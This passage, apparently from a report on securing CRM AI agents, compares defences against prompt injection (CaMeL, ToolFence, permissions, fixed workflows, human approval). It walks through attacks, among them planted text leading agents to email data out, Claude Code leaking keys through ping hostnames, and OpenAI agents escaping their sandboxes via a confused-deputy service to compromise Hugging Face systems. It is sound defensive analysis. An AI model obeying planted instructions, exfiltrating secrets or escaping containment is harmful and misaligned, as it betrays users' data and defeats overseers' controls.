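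The first two agents treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then copied the summary, including the planted request, into its instructions to the messaging agent. Because CaMeL agents trust their instructions, the messaging agent added a step that emailed the data out, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with the separate channels. These attacks were part of a general test, and someone who knew how a firm's agents were connected could target the gap directly and might succeed more often. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

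ToolFence is designed to recover more of the lost work. It leaves the agent's usual loop in place and turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, where its inputs must come from and how many times the agent may use it. Ordinary software checks every call against the list. If the agent needs an unforeseen step, a separate model can grant a new permission.

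Checking where a tool's inputs come from helps when an attacker leaves the agent's choice of tool unchanged but alters one of the inputs. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a planted message supplies a different account. ToolFence blocks the payment because the account number didn't come from the bill. When Li and colleagues switched this check off in one test with Llama 3.3, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

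On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attacks succeeded against ToolFence, and the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, only two percentage points below the undefended agent. AgentLAB's attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time. ToolFence relies on a language model to review new permissions, and some attacks got past it by making a harmful step look necessary.

Five failures in a smaller test all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's bank account as a new landlord's. Source tracking cannot help once the user believes the lie. If the scheduling firm's accountant types a fraudster's bank details into a request, the software will record the accountant as their source.

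CaMeLoT checks every path the program could take, before it runs, for any that breaks a rule, such as sending a discount before a manager has approved it. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only when it reached the discount, perhaps after many other steps.

### The case for not trusting the model

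*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general argument for this kind of design. It recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an app that may be faulty or hostile. A separate component must check every action the model tries to take, and the agent should have only the permissions its current task needs.

Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could contact unknown sites, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. Following a planted instruction, it read secret keys and put them in the name of the site it pinged. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker, much as in SalesBleed.

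The paper gives several reasons to prefer rules outside the model. People can read such a rule, see why it blocked an action, and sometimes prove that the software enforces it. Removing a permission also leaves everything the old rules blocked still blocked, whereas retraining a model may make it resist one attack better and another worse.

One objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way around any rules. The paper discusses a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with some safeguards off, broke out of their isolated environments and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. The network rules had stopped the agents from connecting to the internet directly, but a shared service for downloading software could make requests for them, which made it a confused deputy. The paper concludes that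 the rules were incomplete rather than useless. That is fair, but the incident also shows that large companies can get such rules wrong.

Information-flow control, such as CaMeL's tags, tracks where data came from and where it may go. Another difficulty is that when a model reads several texts and writes one, nobody can reliably tell which text shaped which words, so the software has to give the output the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, almost every value carries almost every label. A draft that drew on one web lead, the price list and five deals would count as both untrusted and confidential, and a strict policy would block it.

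Security engineers handle this with controlled exceptions. Declassification lets specific private information out, and endorsement lets specific untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose. The scheduling firm might declassify the price it quotes to a customer, or endorse a cancellation from a customer who has signed in. Someone has to decide on each exception, and a careless one can let private information leak or untrusted text control the agent's actions.

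### When the customer's words have to matter

The most practical objection is that much CRM work is doing what customers ask. An agent that plans everything before it reads the message can't "deal with whatever the customer needs". Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ToolFence, found that defences tested on simpler tasks performed much worse when the agent had to adapt to what it read. Under attack, the SecAlign model completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, their benchmark of changing tasks. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with defences than without them. Several of the defences were filters or trained models, so the loss isn't limited to designs like CaMeL.

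*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents are useful partly because they can learn what to do from documents they find, and that no established policy determines which of those instructions an agent should follow. Web browsers face a similar problem with code that a page loads from elsewhere, and they run it with restricted permissions. But a browser can usually identify which site the code came from, while an agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence.

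A firm can still let customers choose among actions it has prepared. In CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, untrusted data can determine which branch of a program runs but can't add a branch. The program for an incoming email could have the quarantined model classify the request as a cancellation, a refund, a call booking or "something else". For a cancellation, the software checks that the customer has signed in and owns the order, then cancels it. Requests classified as "something else" go to an employee.

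An attacker who writes the email can also pick the branch, so each branch has to be safe for anyone who can reach it. The branch for cancelling needs the identity check, while the branch for booking a call probably needs only a limit on how many calls one person can book.

How useful the agent is under this restriction depends on how many messages end up as "something else". If it is one in twenty, the firm loses little. If half of its customers have unusual problems, employees will do most of the work and the agent may not be worth buying. The scheduling firm can estimate the share by sorting a few hundred past emails before it builds anything.

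### Narrower permissions

Firms that buy a ready-made agent usually can't rebuild it around two models, but they can change what it can access. An agent that inherits a sales representative's permissions can read whatever the representative can. That is convenient, but it helped make SalesBleed possible.

The scheduling firm could give the agent that answers new leads access only to leads and the price list. The database would then refuse the request for deal sizes, whatever the model did. The representative would have to use another agent, or a separate session, for questions about open deals. The separation works only if the two agents or sessions don't pass text to each other freely, as the job-applicant test showed.

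Permissions set for whole types of record can still be too broad. ForcedLeak took other leads' email addresses, which any agent with permission to read all leads can reach. A tighter rule would let the agent read only the lead that the representative asked about. That would also stop the bulk theft seen in PipeLeak, but it would rule out any feature that compares leads.

Permissions also don't ensure that an action is right. An agent allowed to update a lead's status can set it wrongly at a stranger's request, and one allowed to email a customer can send that customer false promises.

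### Fixed workflows

A workflow fixes the order of steps in code and uses the model only for parts that need language. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends similar designs. These designs make agents safer by limiting which tasks they can do.

Salesforce's guidance for architects separates logic that runs as code from instructions the model interprets, which gives its customers a way to set these limits. If the scheduling firm only instructs the model never to offer more than 10% off, a persuasive email may still get it to offer 30%. Code that rejects any quote with a larger discount would block that offer even if the model made it. Code can also restrict who receives a reply, how many records a query may return, and the order of steps, such as checking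 identity before cancelling.

With a fixed workflow, the firm has to anticipate what customers will want and maintain the code as its products and rules change. It also gives up much of what vendors advertise, such as the ability of an agent like Hunter to make its own plans. Code can check the size of a discount much more easily than the meaning of a paragraph, so a misleading sentence in an otherwise correct email will usually get through.

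### Do people read what they approve?

Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three of Meta's properties. Salesforce pointed to it during the PipeLeak dispute and later required it by default before an agent posts in Slack. Human approval can stop attacks that no rule covers, but only if the person reviewing the action notices that something is wrong.

The best evidence on whether people review an agent's permission requests carefully comes from programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command.

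Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the automatic check had missed.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Willison accepts that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The experiment also used commands, which take some expertise to judge. A sales representative might well notice another customer's deal size in a draft email, but probably not a changed digit in an account number.

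The drop from 17% to 5% is the most important finding for a CRM deployer, because an agent that asks about every record it opens will train its users to click "yes". Asking users to approve a whole plan instead may help. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject them because they dislike them rather than because they spot a danger.

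So the scheduling firm would do better to ask for approval less often and show more detail when it does. It could let the agent read leads and look up prices without approval, and require approval only when a message to an outsider draws on private records. The request should show the recipient, the exact text and the records it came from. A representative who sees that a reply to a new lead includes five other customers' deals has a real chance of stopping it.

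Approval is harder to get for agents that run for weeks, because a request may arrive when nobody is watching. Meta admits that its rule fits background work badly for this reason. Approval also has to come before the data can leave, so requiring it to send the draft email would not have helped against ForcedLeak.
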